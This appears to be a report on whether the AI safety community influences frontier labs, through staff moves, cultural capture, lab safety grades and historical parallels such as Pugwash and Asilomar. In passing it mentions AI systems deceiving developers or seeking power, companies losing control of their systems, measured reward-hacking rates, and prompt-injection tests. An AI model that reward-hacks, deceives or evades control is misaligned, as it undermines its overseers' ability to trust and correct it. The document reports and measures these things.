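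Established researchers depend on labs for computing power and access to models. In autumn 2026 MATS gave each fellow $8,000 a month for computing. At that rate, one fellow would have needed more than four years to pay for the model access that METR got for free to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Some research can't be done without a lab's permission, however much money a researcher has. For example, OpenAI refused to let METR run the model behind most of the attack.

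METR admitted that its need for good relationships with the labs affected its judgment calls. This is about as strong as evidence of influence gets, whether by labs on the safety community or the reverse. OpenAI's informal influence over the report is rated *contributory*.

### Cultural capture

Money can't explain everything, since some people in the safety community turn it down. At Dony Christie's picnic, Marketplace met a guest who had refused a job at Amazon. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested.

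A theory from banking suggests how an industry can win people over without paying them. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak asks why American regulators gave banks so much of what they wanted before the 2008 crash. In one of his examples, a Californian named Barbara Smiley sued Citibank, claiming that its late fees broke state law. During the case, the main regulator of national banks proposed a rule that counted late fees as interest, which meant Citibank only had to obey the law of South Dakota, where it had put its credit card business. Twenty-five states supported Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won.

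Kwak thinks regulators made such decisions partly because they came to believe that deregulation was good for the public, and not only because of the usual explanations, corruption and hopes of a job in the industry. He argues that people form such beliefs partly for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In ProMarket's summary of his theory, regulators are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from someone they see as part of their own group, who has higher status, or with whom they have a social relationship.

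All of these could operate between a lab and the safety community, and each would leave different evidence.

| Mechanism | How it might work in the Bay Area | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An effective altruist at Anthropic seems like "one of us" | Community members rate the same safety policy higher with Anthropic's name on it than with Meta's |
| Status | Lab researchers have hard-to-get jobs and see the newest models first | Outsiders defer to them even on questions where both have the same information |
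| Relationships | A critic may have dinner with the person they criticised | Critics become gentler after making friends at a lab, or blunter after moving away |

The best evidence concerns relationships. One LessWrong user regretted not pressing Anthropic staff at a happy hour, and researchers told Oliver Habryka that they thought more clearly away from Berkeley, although they may simply have had fewer distractions there. The effect of identity is harder to isolate. The community reacted more angrily to OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements than to Anthropic's, but OpenAI had threatened to cancel people's pay, so the stronger reaction was fair.

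Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that capture is very hard to prove. He calls regulatory decisions "always overdetermined", meaning that they have more causes than are needed to explain them, and notes how hard it would be to learn how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. Another difficulty is that some of the rules banks wanted had plausible arguments behind them. Likewise, an outsider who praises Anthropic's scaling policy may have read it and thought it was good.

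The comparison with banking is also imperfect because most safety researchers have no duty to oversee a lab and no power to punish one. Embedded evaluators such as METR are the closest to regulators. A lab can gain the approval or silence of other researchers, or hire them.

### Carlsmith goes to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy. He led a team that investigated the beliefs behind its AI grants, and wrote long reports on how AI systems might seek power or deceive their developers. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design the constitution for Claude, which sets out the character and behaviour the company wants its AI model to have.

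In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) estimated a double-digit percentage chance that companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's entire future. He thought that no private company should be able to impose such a risk and that no developer, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence.

He went anyway because he thought the constitution would matter more as models became more capable, and that his background suited him to work on it. He also wanted to see from the inside what he had been writing about, and to work with people who might put his ideas about alignment into practice. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, since a frontier lab can study the most advanced models, publish evidence of danger and support regulation. But he was wary of any hope that depended on Anthropic doing these things even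 if they crippled its business.

Carlsmith accepted much of the case against his decision. One objection to the job itself was that better instructions won't help much if the main danger comes from AI systems that disobey them. He gave this argument some weight but thought a model could also cause a catastrophe while following a badly written constitution.

Another objection was that Anthropic already employs too many of the community's best people, which could encourage groupthink and make others reluctant to criticise it. He said he was "mostly just biting the bullet" on this. He also accepted that having colleagues and shares there might distort his views. People might also take his arrival as an endorsement, and partly to prevent that, he listed his disagreements with the company. He called its past secret non-disparagement agreements bad. He also thought it might one day have to drop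 out of the AI race alone, and wished he were more confident that it would.

In the LessWrong comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, readers pressed Carlsmith hardest about his equity. One asked why someone judging Claude's character should own stock that might fall if he found a serious problem. Carlsmith agreed this was a real conflict. He decided to accept the equity for now and keep thinking about it, partly because he could donate the money and partly because he wanted security and might want to raise children. Another commenter put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year, though Carlsmith's pay may have been different.

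A second Anthropic employee replied that equity had almost no effect on their own decisions. They were more worried about the influence of their social environment, their secure and prestigious job, the wish not to hurt people's feelings and the pleasure of being in the know. Without mentioning Kwak, this employee named status and relationships as sources of bias. Another participant pointed out that people often don't notice what influences them, which is a good reason to doubt the claim about equity but less reason to doubt the biases the employee did notice.

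On the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic thought Carlsmith's post read like a full justification for turning the job down, and suggested that he campaign for an international treaty instead. When the critic checked, 16 readers had disagreed with this comment and three had agreed. Another commenter explained that those who disagreed may have been objecting to the suggestion that Carlsmith was rationalising. One supporter felt good about the move because Carlsmith seemed thoughtful and earnest. His character is relevant to how well he will do the job, but if readers start trusting Anthropic because they admire him, his status will have benefited the company in the way he feared.

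When Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic, the community shaped the lab and the lab absorbed a critic, but the evidence for the lab's gain is stronger. Anthropic certainly got his labour and some of his reputation, and outsiders lost an independent writer who might have reviewed its constitution for them. He still works on the constitution, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*. He had worked on AI risk for years and may well have put some of the community's concerns into the text. Showing this would require comparing drafts from before and after he arrived, and finding changes that his new colleagues weren't already planning to make.

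### What lab staff may say

Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to write before he joined Anthropic. He needs the company's approval to publish anything specifically about his work there. He can publish on other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informed of his plans. He said he would have a strong reason to leave if this stopped him from writing as much as he wanted. By the end of January 2026, he had published two more long essays and a talk, on subjects such as how human-like an AI's motivations need to be.

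These terms are generous compared with the controls that OpenAI's former researchers described. But Carlsmith was well known before he was hired, and a graduate in a first job may not feel able to bargain for similar terms. Carlsmith also expected informal pressure, which no agreement can remove.

Lab employees can evidently say in public that AI might kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, put the chance above 10%. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. When a reader asked Carlsmith why he had not signed, he said he was unsure how much public support such a rule should require, and that he might still sign. Without that answer, an outsider could easily have mistaken his ordinary doubt for fear of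 his employer.

Employees probably take a greater risk by saying that their own company should act differently than by giving a general warning about extinction. Chief executives have given similar warnings, but an employee who attacks a particular launch or lobbying position is criticising specific colleagues. One reader of Carlsmith's post thought that many Anthropic staff agreed with its most alarming statements, but that the company's lobbying didn't reflect them.

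### Friends and protest

Protests against the labs have been small, given that the movement fears human extinction. Transformer estimated that a campaign called Stop the AI Race brought between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in March 2026. On 17 September, nine days after Coxon's resignation made AI risk national news, dozens marched from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's offices and on to City Hall. They asked employees of both labs to quit, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026).

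Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, sees a gap between the urgency safety advocates express and their willingness to take drastic measures. One exception is Elliot Callender, who on 2 December was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic. He had argued at Christie's picnic for a complete stop to advanced AI development.

Friendship is a plausible reason for the gap, since it is awkward to protest outside an office where your housemate works. But people with no friends at a lab might also stay away for other reasons. Many in the community think that safety staff do useful work at the labs, as Carlsmith thought before he joined one, and would not want them to resign. Others may doubt that marches change anything. In April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, which gave peaceful campaigners another reason to be careful about their public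 image.

A survey could compare people who are equally worried about AI but differ in how many lab employees they know. If those who know more of them protest less, that would be some evidence that the ties restrain them. For now, the verdict on protest is *no influence shown*. Prominent safety figures broke publicly with Anthropic before its IPO, so the ties haven't prevented all criticism.

### Moving the other way

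Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier lab to spend too little on safety. He feared that a company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out, and he wanted to show that independent checks were possible. He had planned to explain his decision eventually, and Coxon's resignation made him do it sooner.

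Working at Anthropic hadn't made him complacent. He wrote that many of his former colleagues were "terrified" by the risks of the systems they were building. Safety researchers he knew at the labs felt trapped because they believed less conscientious people would take their place if their companies stopped. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck.

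*Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) places Benton in a growing list of researchers who left leading labs after raising concerns. Such lists can't show whether more researchers are leaving the labs than joining them, because newspapers report on researchers who quit with a warning and seldom on the hundreds who stay or the new ones who arrive.

Benton's move gives METR someone who knows how Anthropic works, which should make it harder for the company to mislead its evaluators. But he will also have friends at Anthropic, including Hubinger, his former manager. METR could reduce this conflict of interest by keeping him off reviews of his old team for a year or two, though his knowledge would be less current by the time he joined them.

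Benton's case supports the best reply to fears of capture, that people who work together judge better because they know more. An outsider who never talks to lab staff may spend months attacking a plan the lab has already dropped. Carlsmith planned to stay in touch with people who held a variety of views, but refused to promise that nothing he learned at Anthropic would bring him closer to his colleagues' opinions. He was right, because that would have meant promising to ignore evidence. Labs may benefit too. One reader in the argument about equity suggested that an employee who owns shares could argue more persuasively inside the company for an expensive precaution, because colleagues would know that the employee shared the expense.

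Learning and capture feel the same to the person whose mind is changing. Someone who has learned something should be able to explain it to outsiders and let them judge it, but a lab's confidentiality rules often prevent this. Carlsmith has made his objections public, so if in a few years he no longer thinks that Anthropic lacks an adequate plan, outsiders can ask him which objections the company has answered.

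## Do labs closer to the community behave differently?

OpenAI and Anthropic, both in San Francisco, account for nearly every decision examined so far. If being close to Berkeley makes a lab more careful, these two should behave differently from labs further away. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI help test this because distance and personal ties don't always go together. Meta and xAI have Bay Area headquarters but few ties to the safety community. DeepMind's leaders are in London and have had such ties since its earliest days.

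### Five labs compared

The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, the latest as of December, graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, especially from AI. Its staff collected public documents and survey answers on 37 indicators, such as whether a company has a whistleblowing policy, grouped into six domains.

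Seven experts then gave each company letter grades in the domains they knew about, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the letters to numbers (A is 4.0, B is 3.0, F is 0), averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI fell 0.02 points short of it.

The table combines these grades with the institute's notes on outside testing of one recent model per lab. Distances are approximate, and those for the Californian labs are by road. Longterm Wiki reproduces a press report that places Meta in Menlo Park and xAI in Palo Alto.

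| Lab | Distance from Berkeley | Ties to the safety community | First safety framework | Outside testers before release | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 miles | Strong, among founders and early staff | September 2023 | One (Claude Opus 4.7) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 13 miles | Mixed; many safety staff have left | December 2023 | At least five (GPT-5.5) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Over 5,000 miles | Long-standing, among founders | May 2024 | Three (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | C (2.01) |
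| Meta | 35 miles | Few | By March 2025 | Eight, some only as advisers (Muse Spark) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | 40 miles | Few | By March 2025 | None specified (Grok 4.1) | F (0.65) |

Distance alone predicts the grades poorly. The four Bay Area labs average 1.73, below DeepMind's 2.01. xAI's 0.65 is almost the same as the 0.64 average of the other four companies in the index, which are in China and France.

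Personal ties match the ranking better than distance from Berkeley does, since the three labs that have them take the top three places. But there are ten ways to pick three labs out of five, so this would happen by chance one time in ten. The two labs nearest Berkeley also take the top two places, which is equally likely by chance. The only evidence for ties over distance is DeepMind, which is furthest from Berkeley but ranks ahead of Meta and xAI.

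SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, rated DeepMind lower. In its scores from before its July 2026 update, as reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Anthropic had 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The two San Francisco labs scored well above the other three, which had similar scores. This pattern is at least as consistent with an effect of distance from San Francisco as with an effect of ties to the safety community.

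Tests of the models themselves are even harder to match to either explanation. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results that the start-up Gray Swan published in December 2026. One test measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, while xAI's Grok 4.7 had a rate of 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. But Google's Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

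### Frameworks and pause pledges

The labs with stronger ties to the community published safety frameworks first. METR introduced the idea, and those ties may well have helped it spread to the first few companies. Meta and xAI published theirs within ten months of promising to do so at the Seoul summit. Meta also appears on a UK government page that collects companies' safety policies. Officials could therefore get frameworks from companies with few ties to the community.

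The risks covered by labs' safety frameworks match their ties to the community less closely. The Berkeley community worries most about people losing control of AI. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), DeepMind's framework covered misaligned models and xAI's covered loss of control, while Meta's covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks listed AI that automates AI research but had no separate category for misalignment, though both labs test for it.

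In December 2025, xAI was the only one of the five labs whose framework set no conditions for halting development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that by the following summer the other four had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Anthropic and Meta have very different relations with the safety community, but both did this, probably because they face the same competitors.

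### Outside testing

Safety advocates have long wanted labs to let outsiders test models before release. Anthropic has many friends among these advocates, but the Future of Life Institute lists only one outside tester for its Claude Opus 4.7, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared with eight for Meta's Muse Spark. Meta's testers also finished before the model went into broad use inside the company, whereas OpenAI's finished afterwards, when a dangerous model could already have done damage there.

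The count of eight organisations makes Meta look better than it should, because four of them helped with biosecurity work such as designing experiments, and Meta had bought 49% of another, Scale AI, in 2025. The British institute, by contrast, could read the full reasoning that Claude writes out before it answers. Even so, one reviewer criticised Anthropic for its "minimal external footprint", which is odd for the lab with the closest ties to outside safety researchers. Perhaps Anthropic sees less need for outside researchers because it employs so many of its own. It has since given METR access, but only after the institute had finished collecting evidence.

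Governments also prompt some of the testing. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government wanted the full release of GPT-5.6 delayed so that it could assess the model.

### What founders believe

Elon Musk's record is evidence against the theory that founders' beliefs determine how a lab behaves. He has warned for more than a decade that AI could destroy humanity, and he endorsed Dario Amodei's essay on slowing down. When he launched xAI in 2023, the company named Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, as an adviser. Yet xAI got an F from the institute, which found no evidence of "a meaningful safety team" there. xAI's rewards for reporting security flaws also don't cover problems with how its models behave.

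Someone who knew about Hendrycks and Musk's warnings, but not about the grade, might have written "some" instead of "few" in the table's column on ties. It is easy to decide who belongs to the safety community after seeing who behaved well, but doing so makes it impossible to disprove the theory that ties matter.

Hiring may matter more than what the founder says. Anthropic took most of its early employees from the community, and DeepMind has employed safety researchers for years. Such people can run tests and object in meetings, while a chief executive who is worried but has no safety staff can do little about it. But founders who take the danger seriously are also more likely to hire people who agree with them, so we can't separate the effect of hiring from that of the founder's views by comparing only five companies.

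OpenAI and Anthropic are useful to compare because their offices are close together. Anthropic's founders stayed in the same city after leaving OpenAI, so distance from Berkeley can't explain why Anthropic scores 0.38 points higher. The founders' priorities or the staff they hired might explain the gap.

### Changes over time

Some labs' safety grades have changed a lot even though their offices haven't moved. Meta failed the Future of Life Institute's 2024 assessment, according to the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Fortune (2025) lists it sixth in the next winter's edition, and by summer 2026 it was fourth, after publishing a more detailed framework and running more tests.

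xAI fell from fourth to seventh over the same six months. It ignored the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition, and reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors.

OpenAI's grades are some evidence against the idea that a lab needs community members on its board. It got a D+ or lower in 2024, the year after Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board, and a C+ at the end of 2025. The institute has added companies and indicators since 2024, so grades from different editions are only roughly comparable.

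A lab's distance from Berkeley could still affect its usual level of caution, but it can't explain these changes. The verdict on closeness is *no influence shown*.

### London

DeepMind is a poor example of a lab far from the safety community, because London has one too. The 2020 survey found almost as many effective altruists there as in the Bay Area. Apollo Research began in London, and the AI Security Institute is there. DeepMind managers can therefore hear concerns about AI safety from friends socially without leaving London.

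However, these two organisations date from 2023, so they can't have shaped the beliefs of the people who founded DeepMind in 2010. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis already knew enough about the movement to attend its conference in San Francisco that year. If ties to the community explain DeepMind's relatively good grades, the important ties may be these older, partly American ones.

DeepMind doesn't seem to give nearby testers special access either. Apollo tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it also tested models from OpenAI and Meta. The index lists the AI Security Institute as a tester for Anthropic and OpenAI but not for DeepMind. The omission may mean little, since governments sometimes keep their findings private. But two labs in San Francisco evidently gave testers from London access, so a tester doesn't need to be near a lab to get it.

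DeepMind's location is also less simple than the table suggests. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it in 2023 with Google Brain, a research group based largely in California. The Future of Life Institute could not determine which internal body, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Hassabis's beliefs may matter less if someone at Google's Bay Area headquarters makes the final decision.

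### Who does the grading

Some of the graders belong to the community whose influence this report examines. Stuart Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which helped organise the July letter and has received money from the institute. Jaan Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor, co-founded the institute.

The institute says it chose reviewers who had no conflicts of interest, and nobody has shown that these ties raised a grade. The reviewers also criticized Anthropic, and one said its retreat from its pledges had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". But the ties make it unwise to treat the index as an outsider's view of labs close to the safety community.

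The index's choice of indicators is a bigger problem. Companies can gain credit for mentoring or funding outside safety researchers, answering the institute's survey, and endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence. A lab with ties to the community is more likely to do all of these, even if it is no more careful with its models. Part of the link between ties and grades therefore comes from what the index measures.

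Most of these indicators fall in two of the six domains, existential safety and information sharing. Averaging the letter grades for the other four gives Anthropic 2.68, OpenAI 2.15, DeepMind 2.00, Meta 1.25 and xAI 0.43. The order stays the same, which is some reassurance, though the same panel set these grades too.

The institute also admits that it can't always tell poor safety from poor disclosure. A company that tests carefully but publishes little will score badly. Mistral, the French company that came last, told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, and it did not answer the survey. A company in Paris has less reason to answer a questionnaire from people it doesn't know, so some of the apparent effect of distance on safety may be an effect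 on disclosure.

### Better comparisons

Comparing five labs at a single point in time can't separate the community's influence from the founders' own views, because founders choose both their views and their neighbours. Tracking a lab before and after a move would be better. Suppose a lab opens a San Francisco office and its grade rises by 0.5 over two years, while the grades of similar labs that stayed put rise by 0.4. The best estimate of the move's effect would be the difference, 0.1.

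Even comparing a lab's behavior before and after a move could mislead, because labs decide when to move. A lab that already plans to spend more on safety might open an office near Berkeley to hire for it. The Paris laboratories that Catalini studied had to move because of asbestos, but no frontier lab has had to relocate for a reason so unrelated to its work.

Changes of leadership are easier to find. The 2023 merger with DeepMind put Google Brain's Californian researchers under Hassabis. If his beliefs matter, those teams should have moved towards DeepMind's way of testing and releasing models, even though most of them stayed in the same offices. Internal records from before and after the merger could show whether they did. But Google's practices would probably have changed anyway, because ChatGPT had come out five months before the merger and Anthropic published the first safety framework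 five months after it. Meta also changed leadership in 2025, when it hired Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run its AI work.

Researchers could also track how labs respond to specific requests instead of comparing their grades. Apollo has tested models for OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta, and it could keep a dated list of its recommendations to each lab and what the lab did in response. If one lab followed Apollo's advice more often after its staff began meeting regularly with Apollo's, while the other labs' responses stayed the same, that would be better evidence than any grade that closeness affects a lab's behavior.

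## Earlier cases of scientists influencing decision-makers

Five labs are too few to show whether the safety community makes a lab more careful, and most of the labs' records are closed. Older cases are easier to study because the decisions are long past, the participants have given their accounts and some of the archives have opened. In the second half of the twentieth century, scientists tried to influence nuclear strategy, genetic research and the clean-up of the Mediterranean. They had little formal power, and few lived near the people they most needed to persuade.

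### What makes an epistemic community

The usual account of how such groups gain influence comes from the political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. He uses the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who have four things in common. Ecologists who study a polluted sea would qualify if they shared:

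1. Values. They think a healthy sea is worth protecting for everyone's sake.
2. Causal beliefs. They agree, say, that most of the pollution comes down the rivers.
3. Tests of validity. They agree on what counts as good evidence for this, such as repeated water samples.
4. A policy aim. They use their expertise to get the rivers cleaned up.

A profession usually lacks the shared values of an epistemic community. In Haas's example, economists as a whole are a profession, while Keynesians could be an epistemic community. An interest group has an aim but no shared theory of causes. Under the demanding test Haas suggests, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on.

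Decision-makers listen to experts most when they are uncertain, by which Haas means that they don't understand how a problem works or what their options would lead to. They often admit this only in a crisis, when old procedures stop working and leaders can no longer tell which policy would help them stay in power. Experts can then explain the causes, point out who would gain or lose, and rule out some options as unworkable. They may even change what leaders see as their own interests. To keep this influence, experts need posts in the ministries and agencies that carry out policy.

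Physical closeness plays only a small part in this theory. Haas writes that members needn't meet regularly in a formal way, since ideas also travel through journals, conferences, joint research and private contacts. He does think that ties among the experts give moral support to those with unpopular beliefs and discourage them from recanting. The group houses in Berkeley seem to have much the same effect.

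### Pugwash and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited their defences against each other's nuclear missiles. The treaty left both populations exposed to attack, but its supporters reasoned that defences would set off an arms race. If one side could shoot down 300 warheads, the other would build at least 300 more, and both would have spent a fortune without becoming safer.

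American strategists and scientists worked out much of this thinking among themselves. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, lists Jerome Wiesner, McGeorge Bundy and Henry Kissinger among those who attended a Harvard-MIT arms control seminar around 1960. Wiesner and Bundy were soon advising President Kennedy, and Kissinger was Nixon's national security adviser when the two governments negotiated the treaty. This part of the history supports the argument for living close together, since a group that met in one city developed a set of ideas and some of its members then went into government. In a study for Haas's special issue, Emanuel Adler argues that the group's ideas spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the treaty.

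American scientists' arguments against missile defences reached Moscow through occasional meetings with Soviet scientists. The Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both blocs, began in 1957. In *Arms Control Physics*, the physicist Frank von Hippel describes conversations in 1964 in which American scientists told Soviet colleagues that missile defences would not stop a determined enemy, and proposed a treaty to limit them. By his account, Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, later helped to persuade their government. Evangelista thinks that Soviet scientists had privileged access to their leaders because scientists were respected, while American scientists had to compete with other groups for attention.

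A draft report in Millionshchikov's papers, written for his academy in September 1972, traces six agreements to Pugwash proposals, including the ABM Treaty. It says the meetings were important because people who knew the problems well could unofficially inform the government bodies responsible for them. The draft was written four months after the treaty, so the claim isn't a later invention. But Millionshchikov took part in Pugwash and was telling his colleagues how useful it had been, and six agreements in 15 years is a suspiciously good record.

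Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms Control Advisers* recounts a letter from the 1980s in which Soviet scientists gave American physicists similar credit. The Soviet scientists were asking whether the Americans still opposed missile defences, so they had a reason to be generous with credit. They also dated the persuasion to the late 1960s rather than 1964, which fits events better. At a summit in New Jersey in June 1967, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, asked the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences, and Kosygin defended them. The Soviet leadership was evidently still unconvinced three years after the conversations von Hippel describes, and by then it was hearing the same argument through official channels.

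Someone doing process tracing would want a record of Soviet leaders discussing the argument and saying where it came from. For his book *Unarmed Forces*, Matthew Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews. He concluded that activists and scientists from abroad were at times crucial in encouraging moderate Soviet policies, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. He was disputing a common view that their influence was negligible. However, the Soviet archives held less than one might hope, according to *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Russian Peace and Democracy's notes on a conversation with him.

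Both governments also had their own reasons to sign. Evangelista mentions rough equality in nuclear strength, the cost of the arms race and, in the United States, public pressure. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty served disarmament, stability and national advantage. An official who wanted only national advantage could have supported it without hearing the scientists' arguments about arms races. The scientists' influence was probably *contributory*, because they supplied much of the reasoning and an early proposal, but the two governments might have agreed on some limit without them.

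Evangelista contrasts the rare unofficial contact between Americans and Soviets with today's much more extensive contact between Americans and Chinese, which makes a meeting of arms control scientists less "special". Frequent contact may have the same effect in the Bay Area. A manager at Anthropic can get opinions from Berkeley any day, whereas a Soviet official whose colleague had just come back from Pugwash was hearing something he could hear almost nowhere else. Even though such contact was rare, American and Soviet institutions tended to dismiss the scientists as "amateurs", according to *Unarmed Forces*, a Physics Today review of Evangelista's book.

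### Asilomar

In 1971 the Stanford biologist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that can live in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor, near New York. Robert Pollack, who was teaching there, was alarmed and telephoned Berg, who consulted other colleagues and postponed the experiment. Pollack had no power over Berg's laboratory, but his call probably changed its plans. People hope for this kind of influence in the Bay Area, though Pollack heard of the plan by chance and was on the other side of the country.

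Other biologists soon made it much easier to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. In a July 1974 letter in *Science*, Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and on experiments that would use DNA from animal viruses. The signatories couldn't enforce the pause, but nobody is known to have broken it.

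In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would still have to wait. The agreement was voluntary, but in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, issued rules along these lines, and scientists who ignored them could lose their funding. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels follow the same principle of matching precautions to the estimated danger.

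The biologists met only occasionally, and most worked at universities, but some had roles in official bodies. Berg led a National Academy of Sciences committee on the subject, and Maxine Singer, another organiser, worked at the NIH.

Critics objected that the scientists were regulating themselves. The organisers limited the discussion to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to begin and end the pause. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, delayed some research at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents examined it.

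Self-interest is the main alternative explanation for the rules. Biologists had reason to fear that politicians would write harsher rules if they did nothing, and lawyers at Asilomar warned them about lawsuits. Self-interest explains the original pause less well, because in 1974 few politicians had heard of recombinant DNA and the signatories were delaying their own work. The scientists had a decisive influence on the pause, but the people they persuaded were mostly other scientists.

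### The Mediterranean

The United Nations Environment Programme brought Mediterranean governments together to adopt a joint plan in 1975 and a treaty in 1976 to control pollution. The first detailed rules covered dumping and oil spills from ships. Ecologists thought these missed much of the problem, which came from sewage, factories and farms. In 1980 the governments agreed to rules for pollution from land too.

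Haas studied the plan before he wrote his general theory. He compared countries where ecologists who backed the plan gained government posts with countries where they did not. Governments that had appointed the ecologists supported the plan more strongly and changed their own policies more. Algeria is the most telling case because its leaders at first suspected that environmental rules would slow industrial growth, but came to accept them as ecologists gained a place in the administration.

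The ecologists lived in different countries around the sea and kept in touch through regular meetings and joint monitoring, but their daily contact was with officials at home. Once they had government posts, they were no longer outsiders, and some of what they achieved came from formal power.

Selection could explain much of this pattern. A government that has already decided to take pollution seriously will set up an environment agency and hire ecologists to staff it. Haas notes that 118 countries created agencies for the environment and natural resources between 1972 and 1982, most of them far from the Mediterranean. Tourism also gave several governments a reason to want clean beaches. Algeria fits this explanation less well because its leaders began as sceptics, but something else might have persuaded them first and led to the appointments. *Contributory* is a fair rating here too.

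### Criticisms of the theory

People remember these cases partly because the experts got some of what they wanted. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) complains that most later research on epistemic communities focused too narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases. If 100 groups of scientists lobbied their governments and ten got their way, case studies of those ten would not show what made them succeed, because the other 90 may have done the same things.

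Haas's special issue included a less encouraging case, G. John Ikenberry's study of economic planning after the Second World War, which found that economists could agree only on matters away from the main political fights. Haas also cites earlier research that found scientists had only slight and passing effects on American policy. He recommends comparing countries where a community was active with countries where it wasn't, as he did for the Mediterranean, but this takes far more work than describing a single success.

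Another criticism is that politicians pick the experts who suit them. A minister who has settled on a policy can find a professor to justify it, and can blame the professor if it fails. Haas concedes this but replies that experts appointed for political reasons may still impose their own views. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because an appointment can count as evidence of influence whether the minister wanted advice or political cover.

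Influential experts can also be wrong. Haas says plainly that an epistemic community provides consensus and not necessarily truth.

### Which conditions hold for AI labs

Some effective altruists see the arms control scientists as forerunners. *Linkpost*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Adler's study, compares the two communities and concludes that groups of experts can greatly influence powerful institutions. The conditions that helped the earlier scientists only partly apply to AI labs.

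| Condition | Does it hold for AI labs? |
|---|---|
| Decision-makers are uncertain | Partly. Nobody knows how dangerous the next models will be, but lab leaders see the test results first |
| A crisis has shaken old assumptions | Yes. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training and admitted investigators |
| The experts share values | Mostly. They want to prevent a catastrophe |
| The experts share causal beliefs | Partly. They disagree about whether safety researchers at labs reduce the danger or add to it |
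| The experts agree on tests of validity | Weakly. Biology tests have given ambiguous results, and critics question the studies of scheming |
| The experts share a policy aim | No. Some want development to stop, and others want evaluators inside the labs |
| The experts hold posts with authority over the decision | Rarely. Paul Christiano's seat on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee is an exception |

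By Haas's definition, the safety community as a whole is closer to a social movement than to an epistemic community. The people who design model evaluations and scaling policies fit his definition better, because they largely agree on methods and on what they want from the labs. Their influence is also among the best documented. For example, ARC Evals had a part in Anthropic's first scaling policy.

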